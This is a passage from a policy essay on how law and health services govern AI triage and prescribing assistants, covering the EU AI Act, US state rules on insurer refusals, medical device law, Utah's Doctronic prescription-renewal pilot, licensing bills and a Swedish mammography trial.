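Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how unequally suppliers and users share responsibility for automation bias, and how hard it is to enforce a duty to make someone aware of it. Even where the duty is enforceable, awareness may not help much, since ChatGPT's errors misled the Pakistani physicians despite their training.

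The Act also gives a person a right to an explanation if a decision based on a listed system's output significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the wording, which requires the explanation to cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. For the woman whose kidney referral was returned, the explanation would have to mention the missing urine test, not only say that other patients were sicker.

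Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on them to identify which systems are high-risk, so it will probably have little effect until they apply.

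Systems already in use when the rules start need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A health authority that introduces a triage assistant in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before the duties apply. They could apply sooner if the supplier replaces the underlying language model, as suppliers often do, because that could well count as a significant change.

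### Approving but not refusing

American states have regulated a narrower decision, a health insurer's refusal to pay for care it considers medically unnecessary. Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026) lists dozens of these laws, five of which are in the table.

| Law | What software may do | What only a clinician may do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Support the review | Deny, delay or modify care | January 2025 |
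| Illinois, Public Act 103-0656 | Approve care, if the automated process is accredited | Refuse it | January 2025 |
| Texas, SB 815 | Administrative work and fraud detection | Make any part of a refusal | September 2025 |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | Recommend a refusal | Refuse, after reviewing the case individually | July 2026 |
| Washington, SB 5395 | Approve care, if it considers the patient's own circumstances | Refuse it | Partly June 2026, partly January 2027 |

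The principle that a clinician must be involved in refusing care is older than AI. Missouri has required a clinician to evaluate insurers' refusals since 1997, and a 2017 Arkansas law lets any "qualified person" approve a request but only a physician refuse one. Legislators wrote these rules to control insurers' clerks, and software now does the clerks' work.

The law has good reason to treat approvals and refusals differently. An insurer loses money when it wrongly approves an operation, so it has a strong incentive to find the mistake. A wrong refusal saves the insurer money and harms the patient, who often doesn't know that the refusal was wrong. The law requires a clinician for refusals because otherwise nobody would have both the motive and the knowledge to check them.

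This works less well in a public service with a fixed number of places. Suppose a physiotherapy clinic can take 100 new patients a month and 140 apply. Software immediately approves the 100 clearest cases, and the other 40 go to a clinician, as the Illinois rule would require. She finds that 30 of them need treatment, some more badly than people the software has approved, but no places are left. The clinic has followed the rule, but software has decided who will be treated. An insurer could pay for all 130 courses of physiotherapy, whereas the clinic would have to keep some places back for the cases she reviews, or confirm none until she has finished.

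California's wording suits a public service best because it covers delaying care as well as denying it, and public services seldom refuse sick people outright but often make them wait.

A clinician can also sign a refusal without judging the case, as Cigna's doctors did. Arizona's law tries to prevent this by requiring the insurer's medical director to use independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Cristante (2026), in *Can AI Replace Doctors?*, reports widespread doubt that reviewers will have the time or the incentive to judge independently. Texas goes further and bars AI from any part of a refusal. Even there, if software approves the easy requests and passes the rest to a clinician, she can guess how it assessed the ones she receives.

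These laws mostly govern insurers, so they do not determine what a clinic's own triage assistant may do. California has two other laws that apply to assistants more directly. According to RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare*, one requires disclosure when generative AI is used in messages to patients, and the other has, since January 2026, banned AI that gives the impression of being a licensed clinician.

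### Federal pre-emption

In the United States, federal law can override state law, a principle called pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order created a Department of Justice task force to challenge state laws in court and attached conditions to some federal funding. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide updated in August, stresses that the order does not itself cancel any state law, so insurers must still comply with those laws while the courts consider the challenges.

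Older federal statutes limit the state laws more than the order does. States generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, or tell Medicare how to run its programmes. WISeR, Medicare's trial of prior authorisation, operates in Arizona, Texas and Washington, but its patients there depend mainly on the trial's federal rule that a clinician must decide any refusal, rather than on state law.

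Private insurers also run a version of Medicare called Medicare Advantage. In a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's alleged use of an algorithm to refuse care after hospital stays, a federal court found that the Medicare Act pre-empted most of the claims. It let the claims for breach of contract continue because the insurer's policies had promised, probably to reassure customers, that clinical staff would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose the algorithm's error rate. The patients put it at 90% because nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed. That figure has the same weakness as the Australian review figures, since people who appeal are not typical.

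### When an assistant is a medical device

Medical device law can prevent an assistant from reaching patients. In both Britain and the United States, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, prevent or treat disease. These rules normally don't cover an assistant that reschedules an appointment or defines eGFR, but they probably cover one that tells a patient whether her eGFR of 52 is dangerous.

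Under Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, a device's class determines who checks it. Manufacturers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance, but an independent body must assess devices in higher classes. NHS Pathways is in Class I, while Rapid Health has sought approval for Smart Triage in Class IIb. Both systems use fixed rules to decide how urgently someone needs care, so a device's class is a poor guide to how dangerous its mistakes could be.

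The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients, so software that is exempt when it gives triage advice to a nurse can be regulated when it gives the same advice to a patient.

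This makes the reviewing nurse part of the legal test, but a nurse who is able to review a recommendation may not review it well, as the CORA study showed. Chambers reports that FDA guidance from January 2026 further reduced oversight of decision-support tools. By August the agency had not authorised any device built purely on generative AI.

In the EU, a triage tool may fall under two sets of rules. Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's draft as applying the emergency-triage category alongside the medical-device route, but parts of the draft suggest that the category covers only tools outside that route. The supplier's deadline would be December 2027 on the first reading and August 2028 on the second.

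### Duties that bind public bodies

A private company may usually let software make any decision the law does not forbid, but a public body needs a legal power to decide. Generally, only the official or authority named in the law may use that power. Some statutes extend it to machines. Britain's Social Security Act 1998, for example, allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. If a health authority lets software refuse care without such a clause, a court could rule that nobody lawfully made the decision.

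Requiring a human decision can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 Australian case, a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to waive most of the interest he owed if he paid a lump sum. He paid it, and the office later demanded the interest. Two of the three judges sided with the office because they found that no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive anything. By the same reasoning, a patient whose AI assistant offers her an operation might find that nobody had approved it.

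Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Software may apply a fixed income limit, for example, but a person must decide whether someone's circumstances are exceptional.

When the law gives an official discretion, she must use it. The House of Lords held in *British Oxygen* (1970) that a public authority may follow a policy as long as it will listen to someone with something new to say. A manager who tells triage staff never to override the software may be breaking this rule. The rule does not apply if the legislature has removed the discretion, as Australia's did for home care, so the opposition there needed a bill to restore the override.

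Public bodies also have to treat people fairly, which often means giving reasons and a way to appeal. When American states rechecked who qualified for Medicaid in 2023, faulty rules-based systems contributed to hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals. The Petrie-Flom Center describes a successful class action against Tennessee's programme that included a claim for breach of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. People who are told only that they are "not eligible" have very little to appeal against, and an authority that used a language model to rank patients may be unable to give them a fuller reason.

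English law also requires public bodies to consider how a policy affects different groups. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept the details confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. An NHS trust should expect the same ruling if it buys a triage tool without asking how well the tool works for Urdu speakers.

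### Logs, audits and incidents

These rights are hard to use without records. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is too short for much of medicine. If an assistant reassures a woman about a breast lump in January and a doctor finds cancer the following winter, the record of what the assistant told her may be gone. A health service should keep these logs for as long as it keeps the patient's other notes.

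The Act also requires public bodies to check that a listed system is on the EU's register before using it. Taylor Wessing describes a further duty to assess beforehand how the system could affect people's rights, including who could be harmed and what the body will do if harm occurs.

If a serious incident occurs, the organisation must immediately inform the supplier and then the authorities. It must also suspend any system it has reason to think presents a serious risk. Device law similarly requires manufacturers in Britain and the United States to report serious incidents to the regulator, and American hospitals to report deaths that a device may have caused.

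All these duties begin when somebody notices the incident. If the breathless man dies at home after the assistant closes his request, the practice may never connect his death with a conversation that no member of staff read. If a doctor uses a general office chatbot to summarise a patient's notes and it omits an allergy, the duty to report medical device incidents may not apply even if somebody notices, because nobody sold the chatbot as a medical device.

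Maryland requires insurers to audit their AI every quarter and report how many refusals they issued and whether AI played a part, so oversight does not depend on anyone noticing a single case. If refusals for one type of service rise by 10% in a year, the insurer must explain why. A health service could apply the same checks to the requests its assistant closes. It would be more likely to find the breathless man if it also checked the patients who made those requests against hospital and death records.

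## The case for and against keeping assistants advisory

Even where the law lets software decide, a health service has to judge whether it should. The usual argument for keeping assistants advisory has five premises:

1. Errors about access to care can cause serious harm.
2. Current AI systems make errors that are hard to predict.
3. Setting priorities involves value judgements, which need public authority.
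4. Someone must be answerable for the result.
5. Patients must be able to contest it.

The argument's conclusion is that a person should make the effective decision. All five premises are plausible, but they show only that patients need protection, and having a person decide each case is only one way to provide it. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that this way works better than anything else the service could do with the same money. The best objections are to that assumption more than to the premises.

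### Harm from waiting

Opponents of keeping assistants advisory argue that waiting for a person to decide about access can kill someone, just as a wrong decision can. *The AI Medical Services Act*, a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, starts from this point and calls shortages and long waits "present harms, not hypothetical ones".

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests in a day, ten of them emergencies, and recognises nine of the ten. If its results take effect at once, nine people get help immediately and one wrongly waits. If a nurse has to confirm every result and her queue is two hours long, she may catch the tenth emergency, but the other nine patients wait two hours for help.

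The service can avoid most of this loss by letting "go to hospital now" take effect at once and sending only the less urgent results to the nurse. This answers the objection for emergencies but saves the nurse little time. If the assistant also sends 10% of the other 990 patients to hospital, she still has 892 results to review, which would take about 45 hours a day at three minutes each. Anyone who wants a person to make every decision has to explain how the service would staff those hours. A service that can't staff them could require review only for the most dangerous results, such as self-care advice that closes a request.

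### Human mistakes

People also make mistakes that are hard to predict. The odds of rating a seriously ill caller as non-urgent varied about sixteenfold among NHS 111 clinicians, and no caller could know which clinician would ring back. A fair test compares the assistant's error rate with that of the staff who would otherwise do the work, in normal working conditions, rather than with that of an ideal nurse.

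Two systems with the same error rate can carry different risks. If 50 nurses each handle 200 patients a month, and one nurse never learned that a heart attack can feel like indigestion, her gap in knowledge endangers only patients among her own 200. If a single assistant with the same gap handles all 10,000, every patient whose heart attack feels like indigestion is at risk, and no colleague on the next shift knows better. On the other hand, the service can correct the assistant once for everybody, while it may never find out about the nurse's gap.

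Shared faults make software more dangerous until someone detects them, but easier to fix afterwards. This is a strong reason to track what happens to patients, but a weaker reason to have a person approve each case. If the system is already accurate, reviewers can add more errors than they remove by changing correct results.

The premise also applies much less to rules-based algorithms such as Australia's home-care tool, because anyone with the rules can predict their results. It is true of language models today but may not stay true. A service that bases its whole case for human decisions on unpredictable errors should be ready to change its position when a good trial shows that such errors have become rare.

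### Choosing the rule and leaving the cases

When three patients needed one operation, each came first under a different rule, and no medical fact could determine which rule to use. Someone with public authority has to choose the rule, but they can do so once, in public, and leave software to apply it, as the UK does when it ranks patients for liver transplants.

This objection largely succeeds, and the premise even counts against some human decisions. If a triage nurse quietly puts young parents ahead of retired people, she does so without anyone's authorisation, and patients cannot find out or vote against it. A published rule that software applies has a better claim to public authority than the private rules of 50 nurses.

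The case against keeping assistants advisory fails when a language model ranks patients without a rule, because nobody has chosen whom to favour. It also fails for patients whom a rule's writers did not foresee, so staff still need an override.

### Who answers for a result

Hospitals already answer for decisions that no individual made. A laboratory machine may measure the potassium in thousands of blood samples a day, and many laboratories release normal results automatically. If a faulty machine harms a patient, she can complain to the hospital or sue it, even though nobody signed her result.

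Requiring a person to decide each case can make accountability worse if, as Ben Green warns, a nurse takes the blame for software that a manager chose. Holding the manager responsible would be fairer, and also more useful because the manager can change the software and the nurse's workload.

The weakness of this objection is that several institutions may be involved. The supplier can blame the hospital's settings, the hospital can blame the supplier's model, and the patient may not have the money to find out which is right. An institution can take the place of an accountable individual only if a contract settles in advance who pays for which failures and a named person can switch the assistant off.

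### Reasons and appeals

Software can keep better records than people do. A receptionist who tells a caller that there are no appointments seldom writes down why, while software can store each question, answer and rule with the time. This is an advantage when the software follows fixed rules, but a language model's log may not show why it gave an answer.

Even a perfect log of an assistant's decisions helps only patients who know about the decision and can reach a person able to change it. For decisions to be contestable, a person must therefore hear appeals, but a person needs to make the first decision only when harm would come before an appeal could be heard. A patient refused a knee operation has time to appeal, but a breathless patient whose request the assistant closed may not.

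The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than the usual one. People must choose the rules, be able to depart from them, and hear appeals. They must also decide in advance any case where a mistake could do serious harm before anyone could correct it. Evidence is needed to determine whether software can safely decide the other cases.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, Doctronic, a private AI company, has run a pilot in Utah in which its AI is meant to move in stages from advising physicians to renewing prescriptions by itself. State and federal laws technically do not allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

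The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine.
2. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds one with a different dose, a physician takes over.
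3. The AI asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a physician. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes antidepressants, contraceptives and apixaban, which prevents blood clots.

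With the blood thinner apixaban, both renewing a prescription immediately and delaying it can harm a patient. A patient who runs out on a Friday may have a stroke before she can see a doctor. But if her kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription, the old dose may cause dangerous bleeding. To choose correctly, the AI has to ask about a recent kidney test, and she has to remember the result.

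Physicians become less involved as the pilot proceeds. Utah has since approved a similar plan for Nolla Health (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | 100 patients |
| Software decides, physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, every renewal | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
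| Software decides, physician reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

The AI is advisory in the first stage and in effect makes the decision in the other two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's second stage differently, with physicians checking only 10% of cases. The state should clarify which account is correct, because the 10% rate would mean checking a tenth as many renewals at the stage when mistakes can first reach patients.

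### The pilot's results so far

In the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They thought 31% of the cases passed to them had not needed a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months in, records no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit.

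These results are a reasonable start, but they do not show that the AI can work alone. A physician approved every renewal, so the lack of serious incidents reflects the physician's work as well as the AI's. The sample is also small. Even 250 patients without a serious incident would be compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%.

In the most favorable figure, at least one of two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed a case only if the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked the patient on apixaban about her kidneys, a physician might notice the omission but would not know her answer.

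The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a better comparison, since two careful physicians sometimes disagree. It still doesn't show whether patients took their medicine more reliably or stayed out of hospital.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. In their letter, quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, they argued that patients who get refills without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

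The state refused the next day. Its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) argued that the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal. That was a fair defence of the first stage, but it does not apply to the later stages, which the pilot exists to test. Seven months in, Doctronic was still in the first stage. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that designs of this kind make human review intermittent.

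Doctronic says in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the board is holding the AI to a standard that physicians often miss. A trial could settle this by assigning patients at random to the AI or to the usual route, then comparing how many days they go without medicine and how many end up in hospital, but the pilot has no such comparison.

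In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026), a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but criticises the lack of a planned independent evaluation. The state has since begun such an evaluation, removed one drug from the list and tightened its requirements on health records.

Mello also finds it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable for injuries. The agreement makes the company responsible for running the system and lets harmed patients seek any legal remedy. But the state also promises not to enforce several rules of professional conduct against a clinician who serves only as the named prescriber and relies on the AI without contacting the patient. In the later stages, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who did not make the decision and whom the licensing authority will not discipline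 for it. An institution can be answerable for prescriptions without a person being answerable for each one, but then the label should name the institution. The state says in its slides that it has updated the pilot's terms to clarify liability.

Doctronic's agreement rules out new prescriptions, but by October 2026 the state had allowed another company, Nolla, to issue them with its AI. This looks like the "scope creep" that Mello warned about, although the risk to patients is probably lower. Nolla's system covers only creams and other skin treatments, excludes severe acne and chooses from treatments approved in advance. A wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong dose of apixaban, so whether a prescription is new or a renewal is a poor guide to its risk.

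### Bills to license clinical AI

Utah's waivers are temporary, but the Cicero Institute wants states to license AI permanently. Under its bill, a company could become an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider" and practise medicine through its software. The company would need to have insurance, make sure patients knew that an AI was treating them, and let them ask for human review.

The bill distinguishes four roles for AI. Informational AI supplies facts, advisory AI suggests options, supervised autonomous AI acts while a clinician can intervene, and fully autonomous AI acts without anyone supervising each case. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the AI's role and on how dangerous the patient's condition is. However, the categories place no task off limits, since fully autonomous AI could treat even critical conditions with the right licence.

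The bill also makes the rules hard to tighten. A new board of 11 members, only one of whom must be a physician, would need a two-thirds vote to restrict what AI may do. If everyone voted, four members could block a restriction that the other seven wanted. The institute says it wants to stop doctors from protecting their incomes, which is a legitimate concern. But evidence that a system is dangerous often emerges only after patients have used it, and the board would then need to act quickly.

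The *Clinical AI Services Act* is a similar draft posted by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that circulates model laws among state legislators. It would also require written findings, with substantial evidence of a risk to patients, before officials could restrict AI in this way. Legislators had not necessarily approved the draft when ALEC posted it.

The bills' treatment of triage matters most for a public service. Both count inappropriate triage as an adverse event that regulators should know about, and both sensibly exempt software that only does scheduling, unless it materially influences clinical decisions.

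Advisory AI for non-critical conditions is also exempt, but this exemption is harder to apply because a triage assistant's job is to find out whether a condition is critical. If it mistakes a heart attack for anxiety, its supplier could argue that it was only advising on a non-critical condition. Both bills judge the condition by the information reasonably available at the time, so a court would have to decide whether that information includes answers to questions the assistant should have asked.

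The Cicero bill also caps compensation for pain and other non-financial harm during a trial period. A retired patient has no wages to lose, so such compensation may be most of what she could claim.

### The American Medical Association

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, is more cautious. Its standing policy is that, with few exceptions, a qualified human should be involved in medical decisions and able to override the AI. The greater the possible harm, the earlier a physician should step in. Under the policy, companies that develop autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures and carry insurance.

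Some members want to go further. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, asked the AMA's section for doctors in private practice to support model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The resolution, which cites Doctronic and the Cicero Institute, also aims to prevent AI "providers" from getting independent licences. It is one member's proposal, not AMA policy.

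The standing policy defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. If a public service applied this definition to triage, it would exclude the nurses who already do much of that work. Physicians also have a financial interest in rules that reserve work for them, as Doctronic does in the opposite rule. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are reasons to seek independent evidence.

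In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged Utah's licensing board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. According to TechTarget's summary of his argument, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants a licensing framework for AI because standards protect patients from unproven practitioners. Someone can support licensing AI without supporting the Cicero bill, because licensing requirements can be strict or lax.

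### What strong evidence looks like

A Swedish trial of breast screening shows what it takes to justify delegating part of a task to AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) report on the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this method or one that used AI.

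In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on some of the images. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The score therefore determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but radiologists still decided whom to call back for more tests.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, without increasing false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, including those radiologists had missed, were 12% less common with AI, although this difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in the number of readings (ecancer, 2026), to roughly 1.1 per woman instead of two.

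The trial compared the new method with the service's actual practice, and it followed the women long enough to count cancers that both methods had missed. Utah has mainly measured how often physicians agree with the AI. Software that helped to find extra cancers might have looked worse on that measure, because it would have disagreed with radiologists who overlooked them.

Health services should be careful about applying this result to triage. Sweden could drop a second reading and still have a radiologist look at every image. Most triage requests get only one human reading, so dropping it would leave none. A radiologist also answers one main question from a standard set of images, while a triage nurse has to work out the question from what the patient chose to write. The trial supports using AI to direct staff's attention, but it did not test an AI that tells patients they need no care.

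### Three policies for the same tasks

A service could keep every output advisory. It could delegate only approvals to the software and leave refusals and delays to people, as several American states require of insurers. Or it could give the software autonomy in stages, starting with the tasks where mistakes do least harm and adding more as evidence accumulates. The table applies each policy to the same tasks.

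| Task | Advice only | Approvals delegated | Staged autonomy by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a routine check within its "see by" date | Staff confirm | Software books | Software books after a short trial |
| Send an ambulance for chest pain | Staff confirm | Software sends it | Software sends it under fixed rules, and staff can cancel |
| Advise self-care and close the request | Staff decide | Staff decide | Staff decide until a large study shows very few missed emergencies |
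| Renew a blood-pressure medicine | Clinician approves | Software renews, clinician handles refusals | Clinician approves at first, then checks afterwards |
| Fill the last operating slot | Staff choose | Staff choose, since approving one patient delays another | Software applies a published rule, and clinicians decide exceptions |
| Give less home care than an assessor recommends | A person decides | A person decides | A person decides |

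The policies agree about the last task and, for now, about closing requests, which software might later do only under staged autonomy. They differ most over prescriptions. Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how many unnecessary ambulances are acceptable for each emergency caught, but much of it is about measurable facts.

Keeping assistants advisory is the best policy if reviewers catch most dangerous errors and patients do not wait long for the review. The experiments in which AI gave wrong advice make the first condition doubtful, at least for staff who see the AI's answer before forming their own view. There is much less evidence on the harm from waiting, because services seldom record what happens to patients while a proposal awaits review.

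Delegating approvals makes sense if a wrong approval costs only money. That is often true for scans and operations that an insurer pays for, but not for apixaban, where approving the wrong dose can injure the patient. Delegation also works poorly when places are limited, as at the physiotherapy clinic. Before delegating approvals for a task, a service should find out who would be harmed by a wrong one.

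Staged autonomy depends on whether results under supervision predict results without it. They may not, because the system can change between stages. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its AI to approve more renewals after physicians judged some of its decisions overcautious. This could help patients, but the physicians had earlier agreed with decisions made by the more cautious version. A system that changes substantially should therefore return to the previous stage.

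The stages also need a pass mark set in advance. Doctronic's agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't say what rate is good enough to move on or bad enough to stop. Without that figure, a company with investors and a state that wants the pilot to succeed may both find reasons to continue. Returning to human checks gets harder once a service has reassigned the staff who did them.

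One large trial could test much of this for triage. A service could randomly assign patients to the three policies and use hospital and death records to count the emergencies each policy missed or delayed. The trial would need about 430 emergencies under each policy to distinguish reliably between missing 5% and missing 10% of them, or roughly 130,000 requests in all if 1% of requests are emergencies. Every patient would have to answer fixed safety questions first, and the trial would have to stop early if one policy proved clearly more dangerous. The next stage of the NHS App rollout, with more than 200,000 patients, could supply that many requests within a year or so.
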